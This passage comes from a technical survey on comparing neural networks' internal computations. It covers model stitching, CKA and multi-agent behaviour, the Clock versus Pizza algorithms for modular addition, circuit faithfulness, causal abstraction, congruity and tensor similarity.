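One response is to change the images used to train the stitch. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations nearly match those for a real image. They train the stitch on these artificial images to reproduce the receiver's own outputs, then test it on ordinary images.

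Suppose the sender recognises cats by a coloured pixel added to every cat photograph. An artificial image that contains nothing resembling a cat can then give the sender the same activations as a cat photograph. The receiver, which detects the cats themselves, responds differently to the two images. A stitch trained on the artificial image will therefore fail on the photograph.

With ordinary stitching, the deep layers of a network that relied on such pixels appeared highly similar to those of a network that recognised objects. This happened even when the researchers trained the stitch to match the receiver's activations directly instead of training it on the task. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares these two training methods. With the artificial images, agreement quickly fell to chance, though it fell less for networks that differed only in their random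 seed.

This test depends on training the stitch on the receiver's outputs. When the researchers trained it on the correct labels instead, the misleading similarity returned. They acknowledge that no independent standard of functional similarity exists, so they could judge the method only by whether its results made sense in cases like this one. All the networks were image classifiers.

### What representations leave out

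Another limit applies to every metric that sees only representations. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, considers how a network would change if someone trained it further. For a linear final layer, the change that one example calls for depends on the activation vector $a$ entering the layer and on the error $e$, the difference between the predicted and correct probabilities. For two examples, the dot product of these changes is

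$$g\cdot g' = (a\cdot a')(e\cdot e').$$

Suppose two tasks use the same images and the same earlier layers, but one has the labels "cat" and "dog" and the other has "indoors" and "outdoors". If each task assigns probabilities only to its own labels, the errors $e$ and $e'$ are non-zero in different positions, so $e\cdot e' = 0$. Training the final layer on one task therefore changes none of the weights the other uses, even though the activations are identical.

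Sweeney's theorem states that such a pair of tasks exists for any metric computed only from representations. The metric must score the pair the same as one of the tasks compared with itself. This follows almost immediately from the fact that the representations contain no information about the labels, but it rules out any formula for predicting from CKA how final layers will change.

In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Sweeney kept the same prompt, ending in "The answer is", and varied only the answer words, such as "Yes" and "No" or "True" and "False". The activations before the answer were therefore identical. The task was to pick which training data would most help with a different pair of answer words. Choosing by activation similarity was correct 20% of the time, which is chance, while a method that combined activations and errors was correct 66.7% of the time. On 100 ordinary text domains,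 however, the two methods performed about the same, at 46.3% for activations alone and 45.7% for the combined method, where chance was 4.2%. The limitation of comparing activations alone matters most when tasks differ in their answers but not in their inputs.

### CKA and how language models interact

These results don't rule out a statistical link between CKA and behaviour in networks as people train them in practice. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a link among 23 language models. They computed CKA for all 276 pairs, including each model with itself, and had the pairs play four games that reward cooperation and do four creative tasks.

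In one game, a model chose a secret word and its partner tried to guess it from a one-word hint. The most similar pairs made about 66% more correct guesses than the least similar, according to a regression that allowed for differences between individual models. Similar pairs also earned more when they could contribute to a shared fund or had to divide a dollar without demanding too much. The effect was weakest in a game of guessing two-thirds of the average of both players' numbers, where it disappeared once the researchers controlled for how far apart the players' choices were.

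In the creative tasks, two models brainstormed together before each wrote its own answer. More similar pairs produced fewer distinct answers, though the effect varied in size and was not always statistically significant. Answer quality showed no clear trend.

The chance-level problem with CKA is unlikely to explain these results, since the debiased version gave the same trends. Similarity also remained the strongest predictor after the researchers controlled for whether the paired models were identical, belonged to the same family, shared a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) or differed in size. The link was strongest for the early layers, which led Potter and colleagues to suggest that similar representations of basic word meanings matter most.

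They also suggest that CKA may stand in for things they could not measure, such as how much training data two models share. That seems more plausible than CKA itself affecting how the models play. Researchers have altered CKA scores while barely changing a network's function, so two models could become less similar by this measure and still cooperate just as well.

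## A disputed case: do networks that add numbers on a clock use one algorithm or two?

Researchers have worked out in detail how trained networks do modular addition, but they still disagree about whether two of these networks use the same algorithm. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 when $p = 12$. Most of the work below uses $p = 59$, which gives 3,481 possible pairs of inputs. Researchers train the networks on some of these pairs and test them on the rest.

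The dispute bears on the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on the same data learn similar internal solutions. If the hypothesis fails even for a task as simple as clock addition, understanding one network may be of little help in understanding another.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Networks that learn this task often turn each number $a$ into a point on a circle:

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

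The whole number $k$ is the frequency. At $k = 1$, consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle. At $k = 17$ and $p = 59$, numbers that are 7 apart are neighbours, because 7 × 17 = 119 steps is one step more than two full turns of 59. A network usually has a handful of frequencies, each with its own circle.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two algorithms that start from these circles. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found the first, Clock, which adds the two angles:

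1. Place $a$ and $b$ on the circle.
2. Multiply their coordinates to find the point at the sum of their angles, using $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$ and the matching formula for the sine.
3. Score each possible answer $c$ by the dot product of this point with $c$'s own point, which equals $\cos(w(a+b-c))$.

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.

The second algorithm, Pizza, never multiplies the two inputs:

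1. Place $a$ and $b$ on the circle.
2. Average the two points. The midpoint is $\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\big)$.
3. Double the midpoint's angle. Absolute values are enough for this, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$.
4. Score each answer as before, which gives $\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$.

On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 10 + 6 both make 4. From the centre, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint between 10 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Doubling either 2 or 8 gives 4, since 16 o'clock is 4 o'clock. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

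Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how a layer of neurons does the doubling. Each neuron computes $\max(0, \cos(\frac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi))$ with its own phase $\phi$, and adds a multiple of $\cos(wc + 2\phi)$ to the score of $c$. If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\!\big(0, \cos(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi)\big)\cos(wc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

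In the network they studied most closely, the sum differed from the integral by only 3 to 5%.

### How several frequencies fill the gap

The Pizza algorithm's weakness is the factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$. With $p = 59$ and frequency 1, this factor is 1 when $a = b$ but only 0.03 when $a$ and $b$ differ by 29, because they are then almost opposite each other on the circle and their midpoint is close to the centre. The gap between the scores of the right answer and the next-best answer shrinks from 0.006 to 0.00015, so a little noise could put a wrong answer first.

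Numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. These are the values of the factor at frequency 1 and at the three main frequencies of a network that Zhong and colleagues trained:

| Difference between $a$ and $b$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 17 | Frequency 44 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
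| 26 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| 29 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

At a difference of 29, adding the scores at frequencies 3, 17 and 44 gives 0.91 for the right answer and 0.70 for the best wrong answer, a much safer lead. The trained network also did better with more of its circles, getting 32.8% of pairs right with only one and 91.4% with three.

Using more frequencies does not remove every trace of the factor. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified network in which every frequency is equally represented and the factor is squared. For 3 + 5, the network's output peaks at the right answer, 8, but it also has peaks half as high at 6 and 10 (twice each input), which Clock would not produce.

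### The evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer transformer. One used standard attention, which computes how much each token contributes and so lets the network multiply information from one token by information from another. In the other, they fixed the attention so that both numbers always count equally, which means it can only add them. They then defined two measures to tell the algorithms apart.

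Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in $E_a$ and in $E_b$. It is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients. Pizza uses only the sum $E_a + E_b$, so the gradients are identical and the measure is 1. For Clock, the cosine similarity at a single frequency is $\cos(w(a-b))$, which averages 0 over all pairs.

Distance irrelevance is the standard deviation of the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation among all pairs. Pizza should give 0, because its score depends only on the difference. For a perfect Clock the measure is undefined, because the score never varies, so in practice a Clock network's value reflects how its imperfections are distributed.

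| | Fixed attention | Standard attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the fixed-attention network failed completely at certain differences between $a$ and $b$. The standard network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

They also fitted both formulas to the fixed-attention network's scores after isolating a circle. Pizza explained about 99% of the variance and Clock about 75%. The formulas overlap, so Clock's 75% does not mean the network was partly using Clock. When Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues generated artificial scores from each formula in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the other formula still explained 81% of the variance.

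To see what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and standard attention in varying proportions. Networks with little standard attention mostly scored as Pizza and those with a lot as Clock, with a fairly sharp change between them. Wider networks needed more standard attention to switch to Clock, perhaps because extra width helps the other layers more than it helps attention. Networks near the boundary may use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

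The debate over one algorithm or two concerns a minority of the networks in these experiments, because many used neither algorithm. By the researchers' strict criterion, 34% of the one-layer networks had circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

### Clock-like scores without Clock

The form of a network's scores is weak evidence of how it computed them. Yip and colleagues studied networks with fixed attention, which should use the Pizza algorithm, but in their main network the Clock formula fitted the scores better, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86 for the Pizza formula.

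The reason is that each neuron also responds weakly at a second frequency, usually twice its main one. Numbers that are opposite on the main circle coincide on the doubled one, so this response is useful exactly where Pizza is weak. It adds a term proportional to $-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$. If we give this term half the weight of the Pizza score, the combined factor is

$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(w(a-b)),$$

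which stays between 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair. The scores then look much like Clock's, although the network only averaged its inputs. When Yip and colleagues separated out the part of the scores that comes from absolute values, the Pizza formula fitted it with an $R^2$ of 0.99.

### One approximate Chinese remainder algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that differ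 by multiples of the divisor.

The theorem can't split up 59 because 59 is prime, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that are similar at a given frequency. At frequency 17, the numbers 0, 7 and 14 have cosines of 1, 0.99 and 0.98, while 1 has a cosine of −0.24. One approximate coset around 0 is therefore {45, 52, 0, 7, 14}. In general, an approximate coset at frequency $k$ contains the numbers within some number of steps of size $d$ from a centre, where $d \times k$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by $p$.

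In the proposed algorithm, the neurons at each frequency give higher scores to an approximate coset that contains the answer, and the network adds up these scores. The algorithm needs few frequencies. By the paper's theorem, four random frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer for $p = 59$ outscores every other by more than 0.4. For a modulus 100 times as large, eight frequencies are enough for a margin of 0.8. But the calculation adds up plain cosines, without Pizza's extra factor.

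To compare neurons with different frequencies, McCracken and colleagues remap them by listing the inputs in steps of $d$. In the order 0, 7, 14 and so on, a neuron with frequency 17 traces a single smooth wave, just like a neuron with frequency 1. After remapping, first-layer neurons from both kinds of transformer and from networks without attention look alike. Before the cut-off at zero, most fit the same formula:

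$$N(a,b) = \cos(wa + \phi_a) + \cos(wb + \phi_b)$$

Networks with one to four layers usually kept 100% accuracy when their neurons were replaced with fitted curves, though in later transformer layers the curves also needed terms in $a+b$. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus in all the designs. With a modulus of 66, which has exact cosets, the networks more often learned the frequencies that produce them.

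The link to approximate cosets is less informative than the fitted curves. An approximate coset can be almost any size, so every cosine is positive on some approximate coset. At frequency 17, that coset contains 29 of the 59 numbers. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that any sinusoidal neuron satisfies their theorem, and they attribute this to the power of their definition. Two networks with such neurons would therefore count as using the same algorithm even if they combined $a$ and $b$ differently.

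The researchers accept that the circuits may differ. They compare this to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a set of linked points, which programmers can implement with different data structures. In their view, Clock and Pizza describe how a network handles one frequency, while the algorithm is what the whole network does with all its frequencies.

### The shape of the activations

A later paper by much the same group makes a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that trained networks with standard attention don't use the Clock circuit at all. They start from the formula for $N(a,b)$ and prove that the two phases determine the shape of the first layer's activations at each frequency:

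- If every neuron has $\phi_a = \phi_b$, the activations depend only on the sum of the two points and form a disc, as in Pizza.
- If the phases are independent, the activations preserve both points separately and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

Clock would instead produce a circle at this stage, with pairs that have the same sum sharing a point. The formula rules out such a circle from the start, so the argument depends on how well real neurons fit the formula.

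The researchers checked the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of Clock and Pizza. In both, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation within a frequency, and the activations formed a disc. They also trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. The distributions for fixed and standard attention were 0.03 apart, on a scale where 0 means identical. Both were 0.17 to 0.20 from the distribution for networks that receive the two numbers side by side, which form a torus. The researchers also counted the holes in the activations to distinguish a disc from a circle or a torus, and mostly found discs for both kinds of attention.

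The original measures still show a difference. Measured by the same distance, the two kinds of attention were 0.21 apart in distance irrelevance and 0.775 apart in gradient symmetricity, which the paper's table labels a very strong difference. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that they are very close under all metrics. An appendix suggests that the difference arises because, with standard attention, some first-layer neurons also have a term that depends on $a+b$. Attention therefore does a little of the multiplication that Clock requires.

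Other researchers have not settled on one view. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites both the claim that there are two algorithms and the attempt to unify them, while *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard transformer as using Clock.

Sager and colleagues also treat Pizza as a separate algorithm. They trained networks without attention using many different learning rules, and every network that generalised had a distance irrelevance above 0.97, far higher than Pizza's. But these networks receive the two numbers side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report high distance irrelevance for that design, so the result fits both accounts.

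Their study also shows how much networks can vary while using what researchers call one algorithm. The effective number of neurons in use was about 154 out of 256 under the standard learning rule, and about 254 when they gave every neuron a learning signal of equal size. Networks trained under the standard rule that differed only in their starting weights had an average CKA of just 0.57.

### Where the disagreement lies

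Part of the dispute is about how to count algorithms, and the answer depends on the level of description:

| What we describe | Are Clock and Pizza the same? |
| --- | --- |
| The answers | Yes, when both are accurate |
| The strategy of combining evidence from several frequencies | Yes |
| The scores at one frequency | No, Pizza has an extra factor |
| The operation that combines $a$ and $b$ | No, Clock multiplies and Pizza averages |

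McCracken and colleagues count algorithms at the second level, and Zhong and colleagues at the third and fourth. Both can be right, as with the two programs that test divisibility by 2 and by 3 in different ways. No experiment could settle which level is correct, though the purpose of the comparison might. The difference doesn't matter for predicting how many frequencies a network will learn, but it is essential for predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong.

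The other part of the dispute is empirical and concerns whether standard-attention networks multiply. Both sides agree that the networks they study place numbers on circles, use several frequencies and add up the resulting scores, and that networks with fixed attention average their inputs. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right about standard attention, two different algorithms can be described, but these transformers mostly use one.

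The disc is strong evidence against a pure Clock in which attention does the multiplying. Yet averaging alone doesn't explain why the standard network, with only one circle, stayed equally accurate for every difference between $a$ and $b$. The doubled frequency that Yip and colleagues found can't be the reason, because keeping one circle removes it. The network may mostly average, with a small contribution from attention that matters when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite and their average is close to zero. That contribution could account for a tiny share of the variation in activations and still determine those answers.

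Researchers could test which algorithm a trained standard-attention network uses by keeping one circle and fixing the attention weights at their average values. Errors should then appear at every difference between $a$ and $b$ if the network relies on Clock, but be concentrated among nearly opposite pairs if it mostly averages.

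## Testing whether two circuits carry out the same computation

Modular addition is simple enough that researchers can work out by hand most of what a network does. For larger networks, they need tests that don't depend on a complete explanation of either circuit. The simplest test is to count the parts that the two circuits share.

### Overlap and faithfulness

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compares circuits inside GPT-2 small. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the MLPs and the attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer). The graph has 32,491 edges, each carrying one node's output to another node's input. A circuit is a selection of these nodes and edges, so the overlap between two circuits can be measured by intersection over union (IoU), just as it can for two features.

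Large circuits, like rules that cover many cases, can overlap a lot by chance. If two circuits each contain a random half of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLPs, their IoU is about 0.33.

Even an overlap far above chance doesn't show that a circuit works. For that, Hanna and colleagues measure faithfulness, meaning how well the model does a task when only the circuit receives the right information. One of their tasks is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave the milk to" with "Mary". The test has three steps:

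1. Run the model on a corrupted sentence, in which a third name replaces the second "John", and store what every edge carries.
2. Run the model on the original sentence, but put the stored values on every edge outside the circuit.
3. Measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer, $m$, and compare it with the whole model's preference on the original sentence, $b$, and on the corrupted one, $b'$:

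$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

For IOI, the preference is the gap between the scores of "Mary" and "John". This gap averages 3.80 on original sentences and 0.03 on corrupted ones, so a circuit with a gap of 3.3 would have a faithfulness of (3.3 − 0.03)/(3.80 − 0.03), or 0.87.

Hanna and colleagues used a fast approximate method to find IOI circuits of different sizes. The smallest circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in a circuit already found by hand had a faithfulness of 0%. On another task, predicting a year later than a given one, the circuit chosen the same way had a faithfulness of 51%. A few edges can matter more than all the rest, and the edge from the input to the first MLP is often one of them.

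Overlap is also an unreliable guide to whether a model handles two tasks the same way. For each of nine tasks, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit they had found with faithfulness of at least 85% and ran it on the other eight. Faithfulness on the other tasks correlated strongly with overlap, at 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges, but much of this correlation comes from pairs of circuits that share almost nothing or almost everything.

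Moderate overlap between two circuits predicts little about how faithful each is on the other's task. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category (for example, diamonds are gems) had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. No symmetric score can represent this difference, which probably arises because the category circuit is much larger. Containment, the share of one circuit's nodes that the other includes, reflected the larger circuit's wider coverage but overestimated the similarity of several other pairs.

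Neither test applies directly to circuits in different models. An attention head in GPT-2 has no set counterpart in a model with a different number of layers and heads, and even two models of the same design may have their heads in a different order. Pairing up the heads first would not be enough, because circuits that work alike could still have a low overlap. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite an earlier finding that larger models' circuits need more components even when researchers explain them in the same way.

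### Causal abstraction

Researchers can compare circuits made of different parts by comparing each one with the same algorithm. An algorithm fits a network if matching interventions on the two give matching results. The theory behind this is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for mechanistic interpretability.

Take a task with four items, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm works out whether the first two items match (call this L), works out whether the last two match (R), and answers "yes" if L and R are equal. To test whether a network uses it, researchers proceed as follows:

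1. Choose the part of the network's activations that is supposed to hold L.
2. Take two inputs, such as AABC and DEFF. In the first, L is true and R is false, so the answer is "no". In the second, L is false and R is true, so the answer is also "no".
3. Run the algorithm on the first input, but with the value of L from the second. L and R are now both false, so the algorithm answers "yes".
4. Run the network on the first input, but with the chosen activations from the second, and check whether it also answers "yes".
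5. Repeat with many pairs of inputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the two answers agree. In this example, the network would normally answer "no" to either input, so a "yes" is good evidence that the swapped activations carry L in a form that the later layers use.

If two networks both fit an algorithm perfectly, this is evidence that they carry out the same computation at that level of detail only to the extent that the test rejects networks that compute differently.

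### Many explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked how selective these tests are, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

One of their two searches started from circuits. They ran every possible part of the network on its own and kept the parts that still computed XOR perfectly. For each neuron in these circuits, they then listed the logic gates, such as AND and OR, that its activations could consistently represent.

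Méloux and colleagues started from algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched an algorithm's intermediate steps with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1. Many algorithms compute XOR. For example, "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a" always give the same output but go through different steps. A network of this depth could in principle use any of 56 such formulas, and they tested two.

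| What they counted | Number found |
| --- | --- |
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Consistent interpretations of each circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Interpretations of all the circuits together | 45,543 |
| Perfect matches for the two algorithms | 159, including some for each |

In networks trained on logic gates, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these numbers, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

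These counts exaggerate how many different algorithms fit, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. For example, the 159 matches are different locations for just two algorithms. But even two can make a comparison misleading. Suppose one team reports the first XOR formula in one network, and another team reports the second in another network. The networks seem to differ, yet both formulas may fit each network equally well. A fairer comparison would test both networks against the same list of algorithms.

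Preferring the smallest circuit does not solve the problem, since it failed to single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues add that several successful explanations may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a network. But they do not show that two networks use the same algorithm and no other.

### Mappings that are too flexible

A network may not keep each step of an algorithm in separate neurons, so researchers usually transform the activations, swap some entries of the transformed vector, and reverse the transformation. The transformation is normally linear, such as a rotation, but the theory also allows nonlinear ones.

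Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible transformation of the activations is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The two most important are that each input produces different activations at every layer, so the input can always be identified from them, and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible answer. A flexible enough transformation can then act as a lookup table. When activations from different inputs are swapped, it identifies those inputs and supplies activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm requires.

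The proof only shows that such a transformation exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible transformations. For IOI they tested an algorithm with one intermediate step, which records whether the name before the gap is the first or second of the two names. It fitted untrained Pythia models with 100% accuracy, even though these models can't do the task. It also fitted trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters that had failed to learn the task, though less well.

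The 410-million-parameter Pythia model started to learn IOI around training step 3,000. The most flexible transformation gave a nearly perfect fit at every stage, even before training began. Linear transformations came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained, so their fit tracked what the model had learned.

In practice, an algorithm whose only intermediate step was to copy the first item stayed at around 50% on the four-item task, even with the flexible transformation. Further tests suggested that the transformation was not flexible enough.

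Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Restricting the test to linear transformations keeps it meaningful but assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't. Without any restriction, every network that solves a task passes the test for every algorithm that solves it, so passing shows only that the networks give the same answers. Researchers can at least run the same kind of transformation on an untrained copy of each network. If the algorithm fits the untrained copies as well, the fit is no evidence about what the trained networks have in common.

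### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva try to show that two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying that algorithm. They call an algorithm at a fixed level of detail an "interpretation" and any network that fits it an "implementation". Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. This compares interpretations by their extensions, just as two rules can be compared by the cases they cover, except that the cases here are networks.

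Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva sample some. Their algorithm, Congruity, compares two models as follows:

1. Find the components of each model that don't matter for the task, and alter them to create variants. The variants should still have the original's interpretation.
2. Record the hidden activations of the models and variants on the same inputs.
3. Check whether the first model is at least as close to one of its own variants as it is to the second model. Do the same starting from the second model.
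4. Repeat with new variants. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of trials in which the first and the second model were closer to their own variants.
5. Compute the score:

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \lvert p_1 + p_2 - 1\rvert$$

If the two sets of implementations are the same, each model is as likely to be closer to the other model's variants as to its own, so both shares are about 0.5 and congruity is 1. If each model is always closer to its own variants, both shares are 1 and congruity is 0. Shares of 0.9 and 0.8 give a congruity of 0.3.

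Congruity can be 1 even when the two sets of variants are easy to tell apart. If one model's variants form a tight cluster in the middle of the other's widely scattered ones, $p_1$ can be 1 and $p_2$ can be 0, which gives a congruity of 1. Reporting $p_1$ and $p_2$ alongside the score would reveal such cases.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on transformers whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions in a programming language that compiles into transformers:

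- Four solutions sort the list first. One of these then checks that neighbouring numbers always differ by the same amount, and another that odd and even numbers alternate.
- Two solutions look for duplicates instead. One of them replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, and checks whether any two counts are equal.

For each solution, they trained 100 variants that used the same algorithm but had two to six layers and widely varying widths. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same solution. It averaged 0.43 between different solutions in the sorting group, and 0.01 between the sorting solutions and the other two. Solutions that share a first step therefore score in between, so congruity seems to measure degrees of similarity.

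Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification (IOI). Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit and that Pythia models of all sizes use a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by altering attention heads outside the circuit, and recorded activations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva are unsure why.

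This agrees with the earlier studies but is weaker evidence than the test with known algorithms. Models in one family also share training data and a tokenizer, which could make their activations similar whether or not they use the same algorithm. To separate these explanations, researchers would need models from one family that solve a task differently, or models from two families that solve it the same way.

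### What congruity inherits from similarity metrics

Step 3 needs a distance between two sets of activations, $H_1$ and $H_2$. Sun and Toneva define it as the error that remains after the best linear map from one set to the other, taking whichever direction is worse:

$$d(H_1, H_2) = \max\Big(\min_{A}\lVert AH_1 - H_2\rVert,\; \min_{B}\lVert H_1 - BH_2\rVert\Big)$$

The maps $A$ and $B$ may rotate or shrink vectors but never lengthen them, so the distance shares several weaknesses of similarity metrics. In the earlier example with four sentences, layer Y was layer X with one neuron's activations tripled. A permitted map can shrink Y into X, but none can stretch X into Y, so the distance is above zero even if the two networks always give the same answers.

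The number of inputs also matters, as it does for CCA. GPT-2 small has 768 neurons in each layer's activation vector, so 200 sentences would be far too few for an unrestricted linear map. The ban on lengthening limits false matches but may not eliminate them.

Congruity avoids some of these problems because it depends only on which of two distances is smaller, so an error that inflates both by the same amount doesn't affect it. But errors that depend on a model's width don't always cancel out, because the altered variants of GPT-2 small have the same width as the original, while a Pythia model may not. Variants of a pretrained model also keep most of its weights, which should make them closer to the original than any separately trained model is, and so lower the score even for models that share an algorithm.

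Sun and Toneva also prove a bound on how different two interpretations can be:

$$d_{\text{interpretation}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d(H_1, H_2) + \text{error terms}$$

Here $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are, for each interpretation, the largest distance between any two of its implementations. If an interpretation is so vague that very different networks implement it, $\kappa$ is large, and similar activations prove little. The paper's second bound is meant to show that interpretations must differ when activations do, but a lemma in its appendix implies that this bound is never above zero, so it rules nothing out. The support for congruity therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

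The result also depends on which alterations researchers allow in step 1, because these determine the level of detail at which they compare the models. As with Clock and Pizza, the answer may differ between levels. Sun and Toneva prove that if researchers may choose any level of detail, any two models with the same outputs count as equivalent.

### Calculating agreement from the weights

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, change the type of network so that a comparison becomes a matter of algebra. In an ordinary network, the non-linear steps prevent anyone from working out from the weights how closely two networks agree over all inputs. In the networks they study, each hidden unit instead multiplies two weighted sums of the input:

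$$y = D\,\big[(Lx)\odot(Rx)\big]$$

$L$, $R$ and $D$ are tables of weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The layer's output is a polynomial in its inputs, and a polynomial's coefficients determine its value on every input. A similar change to attention gives a complete transformer.

Networks with different weights can compute the same polynomial. To compute $x_1x_2$, one network might use a single hidden unit that multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$. Another might use two units, since

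$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

These networks don't even have the same number of weights. But we can put each one's coefficients in a table, with the coefficient of $x_ix_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. The products $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$ are equal, so only the average of their two coefficients matters. After averaging, both networks have the same table:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

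The score, called tensor similarity, compares the outputs of two networks $f$ and $g$ in the way that cosine similarity compares two vectors:

$$\text{sim}(f,g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x)\cdot g(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x)\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert g(x)\rVert^2}}$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over all inputs whose entries are independent random numbers from a standard bell curve. This looks like a behavioural test that would require endless sampling, but it has an exact answer in terms of the weights. For a single layer with one output and no constant terms, and with averaged tables $A$ and $B$,

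$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,g(x)] = 2\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij} + \Big(\sum_i A_{ii}\Big)\Big(\sum_i B_{ii}\Big).$$

For $f = x_1^2$ and $g = x_2^2$, the first term is 0 and the second is 1. Each function compared with itself gives 3, so the similarity is 1/3. The tables have no entry in common, but neither function is ever negative, so their outputs partly agree. A similarity of 1 means one function is a positive multiple of the other.

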